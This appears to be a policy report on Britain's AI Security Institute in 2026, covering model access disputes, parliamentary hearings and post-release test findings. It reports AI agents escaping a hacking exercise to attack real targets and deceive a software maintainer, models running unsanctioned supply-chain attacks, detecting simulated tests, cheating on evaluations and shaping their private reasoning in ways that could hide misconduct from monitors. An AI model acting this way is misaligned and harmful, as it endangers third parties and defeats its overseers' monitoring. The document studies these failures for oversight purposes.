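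The government was much calmer in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, raised the newspaper's report at Prime Minister's Questions. In the answer quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help keep the country safe, but he did not say whether AISI had been denied the model.

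Anthropic gave no public reason for its decision, so outsiders suggested explanations. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He said American officials could see a British-led network of safety institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride thought it "unserious" for Britain to base its AI strategy on AISI beyond the next two years.

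A more immediate explanation was that Anthropic might not have been free to choose its testers. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* had repeated a CNBC report that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), led by Sean Cairncross, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

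A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable because a model that can find flaws in government software is dangerous until those flaws are fixed, and each additional organisation with access adds another possible source of a leak.

But even a short delay could keep AISI from testing a model before release, since its automated tests alone take one to two weeks. It would have no time at all if American agencies used the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows and the developer launched the next day. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, putting American testers first could also mean that fewer people look for faults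 before a launch.

The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which may contradict this claim. American agencies may have finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it before release, or the policy may have been newer or less strict than the official suggested.

It is also unclear whether the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did. Mint, summarising Politico, wrote more cautiously that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request so far". Neither account dates the request, so it might have come after the launch on 1 September.

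ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the request to three other models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can test it as an ordinary customer, but any faults it finds will already have reached the public.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said the affair showed that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. But a British law would probably have done little in this case. Parliament could require a company to submit any model it sells in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. If a British law conflicted with a request from Washington, a company could launch later in Britain or not at all.

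### The announcement of 12 October

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in a speech in London on 12 October that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying the government had worked for weeks with American officials and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at the United Nations in New York and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had hosted leading AI developers. The Telegraph reported that the White House changed its position after Narayan lobbied it.

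The word "retain" implied that AISI still had access, although six weeks earlier Anthropic had launched a model that AISI could not test. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so the wording was consistent with the government's public position.

Narayan's one example, the testing of Gemini 4 Argon in October, was also weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI had started sharing unreleased models again. Argon is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google had announced Argon on 30 September and released it to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Narayan did not list the other models that AISI was testing, so he may have had better examples that he was not free to give.

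The terms of the American concession are still unclear. ONCD may have withdrawn its request, accepted a shorter head start or made an exception for Britain. NDTV Profit, which carried Bloomberg's report, described the result as "preferential access" for AISI. That suggests an exception, but NDTV Profit quoted no American official on the terms. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

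### What Parliament learned

Two House of Commons committees had questions for the government before the story about Mythos 5.1 broke. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models properly before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or ministers were considering legal requirements.

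Onwurah also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who chairs the state research funder ARIA and used to advise the prime minister on AI, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his public post. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to this, and how it would protect commercially valuable information. ARIA is separate from AISI, but AISI needed the consent of the company Clifford had joined. Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. No published reply is known.

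The other committee had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. On 8 July the Business and Trade Committee questioned Narayan and two other ministers in what its chair, Liam Byrne, called the final panel of its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. It also asked that month to meet AISI. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. When AISI finally offered a date, it fell during a parliamentary recess, when members were unavailable. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for an answer by 15 September and copied the letter to Narayan.

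The delay may have an innocent explanation, since AISI had changed departments in July and was dealing that summer with a security incident in its own tests. But a select committee's questions are one of the few checks on a body that has no statutory basis and publishes only some of its results, and this committee waited two months just to get a date.

De Zoete's reply later that month is known mainly from press extracts. He wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He also said that AISI spoke with the company daily and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its "trusted relationships" allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

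In the letter, a named official confirmed to MPs a story that had rested on anonymous sources. Otherwise the quoted passages added little, because Anthropic had already announced that only American organisations had the model and the Cabinet Office had already disclosed the test of Astra. "A range of models" could also exclude important ones. In those passages de Zoete did not say why AISI had been left out or whether the White House had played a part. The public learned of the reported ONCD request from Politico.

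MPs learned more at a hearing on 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech. The committee, by then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to give evidence, partly on whether companies should have to submit models for independent testing before release, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one it thought dangerous. He said AISI did not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for the moment.

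This had been government policy since 2023, but the officials in charge had now told MPs so in answer to direct questions. MPs also heard the companies disagree about mandatory rules. Anthropic's witness wanted them and OpenAI's wanted some, starting with incident reporting, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta declined to support mandatory rules.

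The most useful new information was how two of the companies said they would respond to a warning from AISI about a model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI promised to immediately investigate any warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies, after which the company could halt training or deployment, or abandon the release. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if one of these bodies produced convincing evidence of danger. Both men cautioned that their companies could not always switch off a model that another company was hosting.

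OpenAI could offer some evidence that it would act on such a warning. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Duff Gordon said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough". But OpenAI made that decision by judging its own tests. Under the promises made to the committee, the companies would also judge whether AISI's evidence was convincing. If they disagreed with AISI and released a model anyway, MPs would find out only if someone chose to tell them.

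### Could dependence discourage criticism?

A developer does not have to explain why it refuses AISI access to a model, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. Researchers who fear losing access to the next model could soften a finding, delay it or leave out a company's name without anyone asking them to. After September, they also had reason to worry about the White House's reaction. Ministers have a further incentive to avoid a quarrel. In April, British officials hoped to persuade Anthropic to expand in the UK, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*.

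No published evidence shows that AISI lost access because of something it had published, though the timing could easily arouse suspicion. In August AISI reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests, and within weeks Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model. Several facts count against the report being the reason. OpenAI let AISI test Astra, even though the report covered its models too. Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was only just starting to test Mythos 5. If the White House made its request before the launch, the request alone could explain Anthropic's decision.

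AISI also kept criticising Anthropic's models. On 23 October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a paper on why Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in other people's software during AISI's tests. This is good evidence that the dispute had not silenced the researchers, but weaker evidence that they felt no pressure, because the incident was already public and Anthropic had published its own analysis. Publishing the paper took less courage than revealing an unknown fault in a model just before its launch would have.

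Self-censorship is hard to detect from outside. To find it, someone would have to compare AISI's drafts with the published versions, read the companies' comments and check how long AISI took to publish finished results. A select committee could ask to see this material in private.

The documented caution came from ministers and their spokespeople. Officials told the Financial Times anonymously that they were alarmed, while the Cabinet Office publicly praised its cooperation with Anthropic. Dependence on the company could explain the difference, but so could ordinary diplomacy, since a public row might have made access harder to regain.

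### Scientists, ministers and the control of disclosure

In October Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon while AISI was still testing it, which came close to the "running commentary" he had refused to give MPs in January.

Ministers had begun to abandon the January position well before then. In April Narayan himself revealed that AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview and found it more capable at cyber tasks than any other model it had evaluated. On 20 May he told MPs that AISI had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, according to Westminster Brief. In a House of Lords exchange on 16 June, a minister said that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. The Cabinet Office disclosed the test of Astra in September, when it needed an answer to the story about Mythos 5.1.

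All these statements reported access that AISI had obtained. The January question was riskier for ministers because it covered four companies, and the answer for at least one of them might have been no. De Zoete's letter was the only disclosure to acknowledge a gap, and he wrote it after the newspapers had reported the gap. Commercial confidentiality does not explain this pattern well, because naming a model AISI has tested reveals as much about the product as naming one it has not tested.

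AISI's scientists seem to have more control over the publication of their findings than over announcements about access. They publish technical results under AISI's name, with their own caveats, and there is no evidence that Narayan has blocked or rewritten any. But no statute gives AISI's director a right to publish against a minister's wishes, and by convention British civil servants give evidence to select committees on behalf of their ministers. De Zoete's independence therefore depends partly on Narayan choosing not to intervene.

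It makes sense for a minister to announce a deal on access. Narayan negotiated this one with a foreign government, which is a politician's job, and he answers to Parliament for the result. He is less well placed to announce test results. In April he said that Mythos Preview had completed AISI's "cyber range" in full, and he later had to add that the range simulated a corporate network. AISI's report had made that limit clear from the start.

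Ministers could leave the findings to AISI and still be more consistent in what they say about access. After each major launch, they could say whether AISI had asked for the model and whether it had received the model in time to test it. Under that practice, they would have had to acknowledge the problem with Mythos 5.1 in the first week of September, while they were still hoping to solve it quietly.

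## Findings published after release: Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI usually publishes its results after a model's release, even when it gets the model beforehand. Between August and December 2026, it published three alarming sets of findings about Anthropic and OpenAI models that customers already had.

| Model and test | When AISI tested it | Release | Publication of the findings | Time after release |
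|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, unsanctioned actions | Actions took place 25 to 28 July; dates of pre-release tests not public | 9 June, to selected partners | By 5 August | About 8 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated supply-chain attacks | First results before 3 September; exact dates not public | 3 September | 3 September by OpenAI, 28 September by AISI | Same day; 25 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | Not public | 3 September | 1 December | 89 days |
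| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | Not public; OpenAI says AISI used a pre-release version | 17 November | 1 December | 14 days |

Without the test dates, outsiders cannot tell how long AISI held a result before publishing it. AISI may have had its results on GPT-6.2 Astra before the launch, or it may have finished the tests only days before publishing.

### An incident in AISI's own tests

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents working on a hacking exercise had gone outside the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software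 project by deceiving its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent), but they are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used material it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real.

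AISI ran this exercise, which was meant to compare two simulated networks, more than six weeks after Mythos 5 launched, so the findings came too late to inform the release. AISI also had access to the model before release. It wrote that it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, which suggests that its earlier tests of Mythos 5 had not revealed the problem.

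AISI published its technical paper within eight days of the security alert, and Willison was quoting it by 5 August. By then AISI had reviewed the runs, told GitHub (which hosted the software project) and contacted others affected. It also admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. AISI had unusually strong reasons to publish quickly, because outsiders already knew that something had happened and the mistake was partly its own.

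AISI said it was working with both developers on the investigation, and Anthropic published its own analysis. AISI also reassured readers that the versions it had tested were not commercially available. That reassurance applied more to ordinary customers than to Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, who had received Mythos 5 without Fable 5's block on hacking. Their version may have been closer to the one AISI tested.

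### GPT-6 Astra and the missing comparison

OpenAI had some of AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra before it released the model, since it published them in a technical report on launch day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new AISI test of whether a model would carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by tampering with software the target gets from someone else. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra encountered, so it could not reach any real system. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

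The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own account on 28 September, concluding that Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gave the rates as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

Astra's rate was therefore much higher than the 12 per cent implied by OpenAI's launch-day figures. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95 per cent interval for 60 successes in 499 runs is about 9 to 15 per cent. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when Astra launched, so it may have changed the scenarios or how it counted an attack.

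The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol was more important, because OpenAI had launched Astra as its "most aligned model". In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never had. OpenAI's launch-day account of AISI's supply-chain test included no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers who read it could not tell that Astra had done more than four times worse on this test than the model it replaced.

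Both sets of results may be sound. OpenAI planted tempting targets close to the assigned task, while AISI tested whether the model would go out onto the internet, and a model can learn to resist one temptation but not the other. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the report's discussion of limitations, warning that a test with no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

During AISI's test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do for a customer. But AISI noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits.

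### Did OpenAI change anything?

OpenAI had AISI's first results before the launch, but it is unclear whether they changed the product. In its account of the supply-chain test, OpenAI listed no changes made in response. AISI had also found that OpenAI's summaries of the model's reasoning, which outside users need to monitor it, were sometimes missing. Up to 80 per cent were missing in long simulated hacking exercises. When OpenAI passed on this warning, it did not say whether it had fixed the fault.

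Before release, OpenAI added safeguards, extending its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour to all external use of Astra with tools. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI attributed the stricter controls it had introduced during development to the Hugging Face incident and to its own judgement that Astra might reach "Critical", the top cyber risk level in its safety policy. AISI's findings may have reinforced these decisions.

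AISI had little time to influence the release decisions. OpenAI's report says that limited testing time reduced the depth of AISI's analysis, and that AISI could not complete its tests of how easily Astra could be monitored while working as an agent. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with a near-final version. These limits help explain why AISI published further findings after the launch.

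Publishing AISI's first findings on release day at least brought them to readers quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an assessment by the analyst firm Futurum Group, mentioned the simulated supply-chain attacks by 4 September. But OpenAI had decided which of AISI's results to include and how prominently to present them.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December AISI published results from its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Zero Energy contained no deliberate route for the attacker, unlike the simulated network that Mythos Preview had beaten in April. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test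 in five hours*.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The small number of runs leaves some uncertainty. The exact 95 per cent confidence intervals for the success rate are 74 to 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72 to 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

Much of the press coverage emphasised GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Jakarta Post, for example, reported that the model had taken "just over five hours" to solve the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run therefore gave defenders nearly three times as long to notice an intruder as the fastest one. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with medians of 42.6 hours and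 $429.

The simulated network had automated defences but no security staff to notice or respond to an attack. It was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also turned off one set of standard protections that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though still no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what the models could do from inside a network, but provides little evidence of whether they could have broken in.

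AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or help from a skilled person could all improve its performance. The NCSC thought the simulated company was probably better defended than many real ones, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He added that the test did not show they could evade a capable security team.

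Around the September launch, customers could have found a more reassuring independent evaluation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reported that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI's later result did not necessarily overturn that finding, because the two evaluators used different tests and may have meant different things by "hardened". But it showed that Irregular's result was a poor guide to what Astra might do from inside a well-protected network.

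### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The company said the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking help and that users needed additional vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The claim about safeguards was consistent with OpenAI's launch announcement. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) had reported extra filters for some cybersecurity requests and a plan to give vetted specialists less restricted tools.

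None of this contradicted AISI, which had said it ran the test with safeguards off. OpenAI also did not deny that the underlying model was dangerous. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that the company had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk at launch. The limited public dispute was about how well the safeguards would contain an ability that both sides accepted the model had.

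It is unclear whether OpenAI had the Zero Energy results when it released the model on 17 November. The reply gives the version AISI tested but not the test date, and AISI could have kept using a pre-release version after the launch. If OpenAI had the results, they would have supported its own "Critical" rating and probably would not have surprised the company.

### Why the findings do not settle the release

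Zero Energy does not show how often the same attack would succeed through the product on sale, how easily a criminal could pass OpenAI's vetting or how well the company protects the model from theft. OpenAI's 91.5 per cent refusal rate for the earlier Astra is relevant, but it comes from the company's own test and covers only the model's own refusals. A filter or a check on the user's account may still stop a request that the model does not refuse.

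Withholding the model would have denied users the gains in scientific and professional work that OpenAI claimed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and might have delayed the danger only briefly. Haigh expected open-weight models to acquire similar hacking abilities during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that they are four to six months behind the leading models. Even a short delay could be valuable if defenders used it well.

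The supply-chain findings concern attacks that a model starts unasked, and a filter that blocks users who ask for an attack may do little to stop these. The relevant safeguards are clear instructions, approval for risky steps and monitoring of the model's actions. AISI's test suggests that clear instructions help a great deal, but customers have to remember to give them. AISI also found that Astra followed instructions about how to word its private reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability could help Astra hide misconduct from a monitor, though AISI had not tested whether it would succeed.

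### Cheap tests can understate the danger

Around the start of July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *More compute, more capability* that evaluators can underestimate a model by giving it too little computing power. It reported that raising the usual limits on computation changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. For its own April chart of results on The Last Ones, AISI gave two older models up to 10 million tokens per run and Mythos Preview up to 100 million, so some of the gap between them may reflect the larger allowance.

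Zero Energy shows how much a token or time limit could affect results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million, at least half of the 12 successes would have become failures. With a time limit of one day, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's completed runs would have failed. A developer relying on such a test could have concluded that weaker safeguards were enough or that it could release the model more widely. The mistake would be hard to notice, because a failure caused by a low limit can look like one caused by a lack of ability.

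Computing costs alone are a weak excuse for stopping a test like this early. At the median price, a dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, very little compared with five months of work to build the network. Time before a launch is scarcer than money. An evaluator can run several attempts at once, but people still have to set them up and check what happened.

### Reasons for delay and what it costs

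The best reason to delay publication is to let a developer fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent could access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the flaws that September as an example of how such work leads to fixes. Publishing the details earlier could have put customers at risk. This argument applies much less to a score such as 12 out of 12, which contains no instructions for an attacker and identifies no single flaw for the developer to fix.

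Evaluators also need time to check their results. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, so it cannot rely on automatic scores alone. A report that left out the set-up error in Zero Energy would also have exaggerated what the models had achieved. Checking could well explain the two weeks between the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and the report. It is a less convincing explanation for the 89-day gap for GPT-6 Astra, unless Zero Energy was not ready in September.

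Commercial confidentiality was a weak reason for delay in Astra's case, since OpenAI had given public updates on its preparations before the launch. After the launch, confidentiality could still justify withholding some technical details, but hardly the success rates.

The delay meant the public and Parliament could not use the findings to question either Astra launch in advance, though ministers were better placed to do so. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a UK government press release that AISI was helping the state understand AI systems as they evolved, "not after the fact". A year later Andy Burnham, to whom AISI had addressed a public letter in November, saw the Zero Energy findings before the public did. The day before AISI published them, he called for a clear line to preserve human control of AI.

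Companies and public bodies that might be attacked also lost time to prepare. The NCSC urged them to urgently reassess their defences almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice was new, and businesses had received similar warnings after the Mythos Preview tests in April. Even so, a board deciding that autumn whether to replace an old system would have had a stronger reason to act if it had known about Zero Energy.

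Findings that come after release can still affect who uses these models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the weights and can tighten the filters or narrow the list of approved users.

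## The institute's public letter to the Prime Minister, November 2026

Two days before AISI published its Zero Energy results, its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page warning to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated Sunday 29 November, and AISI and Downing Street published it the next day at Burnham's request. The letter gives the directors' view of where AI as a whole might be heading, whereas AISI usually reports what models did in its tests.

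### AI that builds AI

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". Their central claim, quoted in Self's Politics.co.uk article *Burnham* (2026), was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also saw "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems. *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, HeadTopics' German summary of a report by the broadcaster n-tv, adds that they knew of no method that fully ensures a model acts as its developer intends.

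Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more powerful one without human involvement, and that system develops the next. They thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months". Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that they thought AI-assisted research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

Partial automation could be dangerous too. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies will also be tempted to reduce human checking to save time. Suppose people spend a tenth of a research project checking results, and AI makes the other nine-tenths almost instant. The project then takes about a tenth of the time, and the company can shorten it further only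 by cutting the checks or handing them to AI.

De Zoete and Burnikell also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might "only become available once it is already under way". Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some. If the pace of progress doubled every three months and the government learned of each advance six months late, the pace officials saw would always be a quarter of the real one.

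### Evidence from the developers

The directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. Inc. Russia's summary includes two striking increases during 2026:

| Company | Measure | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of research tasks in which Claude did most of the work, under human supervision | Under 1 per cent | 26 per cent |
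| OpenAI | Work by AI agents that each researcher directed per day | About half an eight-hour day | Nearly six eight-hour days |

AI already played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research, although the company had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing new models. At the prices outside customers pay, the agents OpenAI's researchers used in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

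These increases are steep enough to take seriously, but they are a better measure of how much the companies use AI than of what the companies gain from it. Six days of agents' work may produce one useful result or none, and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices. Neither figure shows how much sooner the next model will arrive. Anthropic also used its own models to rate its research tasks when it calculated the 26 per cent figure.

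De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that many of their statistics came from developers' internal assessments. They also named several things that could slow progress, including shortages of computing power and new training data, and models' current inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. This inability may be a serious obstacle because much original research produces such results.

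AISI's own evidence was stronger for the claim about safety techniques. It had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system covered by its 2025 trends report, and in July agents had escaped the limits of one of its exercises. But the directors claimed only that nobody had shown the techniques would work on future systems, which is a weaker claim than saying they will fail.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* linked the prime minister's remarks to AISI's measurements of hacking ability, which showed that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling ever more quickly. AISI made those measurements itself, so they don't rely on developers' claims. But they are only indirect evidence of self-improvement, because a model can get better at hacking without getting better at AI research.

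### A warning without a release verdict

The directors mentioned Claude as evidence of how much research AI now does. In the passages that the press and Downing Street quoted or summarised, the directors took no position on the release of Claude or any other model. AISI also gave no verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra when it published the Zero Energy results.

The letter went further than reporting findings, because it included a forecast and a judgement about whether safety techniques are good enough. But AISI stayed neutral, because it set no danger threshold that a reader could apply to a product and did not advise any developer to withhold a product.

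It was harder for the institute to remain neutral in this letter than when publishing a test score. If nobody has reliable evidence that safety techniques will work on substantially more capable systems, a reader may well ask why anyone should release such a system, or even build it. A developer could reply that its next model is only slightly more capable than the last, and the directors' warning can't settle that argument because it doesn't define "substantially".

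Their warning also makes the release decision look less important. A model that a company uses internally for months can help build its successor well before launch. A verdict at the end of that period would come too late to prevent this, and AISI's own pre-release tests also come too late.

The proposed remedy was mild for such a serious warning. AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Developers currently decide how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. A common standard would make it easier to criticise companies that fell short, but they could still refuse outside checks. Inc. Russia's summary includes no call for a pause, a licensing law or legal powers for AISI, possibly because the directors considered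 those matters for ministers.

### Burnham's response

On Monday 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons select committees question the prime minister. He told them the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and read out AISI's central claim, including the words "highly uncertain". He added that it was not "all doom".

His office announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. He wanted it to rest on four "guardrails":

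- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

AISI's new tasks included publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies. The Budget had already set aside another £500 million for testing advanced AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street gave no separate figure for AISI.

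The work on standards could give AISI a role that depends less on seeing each new model before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) had argued in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* on 17 November that the institute had a chance to prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading developers, because its access to their models was under threat. But the new role may make it harder for AISI to stay neutral. Once it has written a standard, MPs and journalists will ask whether each developer meets it, and an answer about an unreleased model would come close to a verdict on whether to release it.

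Burnham did not announce any power to make developers submit their models. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will tighten rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. An amendment will commit the government to reviewing whether the rules should also cover its own services.

Burnham also told MPs that hackers had used AI tools in a recent attack that took some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline. Downing Street based this on the attack's "speed and nature", and the investigation was still under way. Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks helped make his warning seem urgent, but they are a different problem from the one the directors described, because criminals can do a lot of damage with AI that never improves itself.

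### Was the letter still independent advice?

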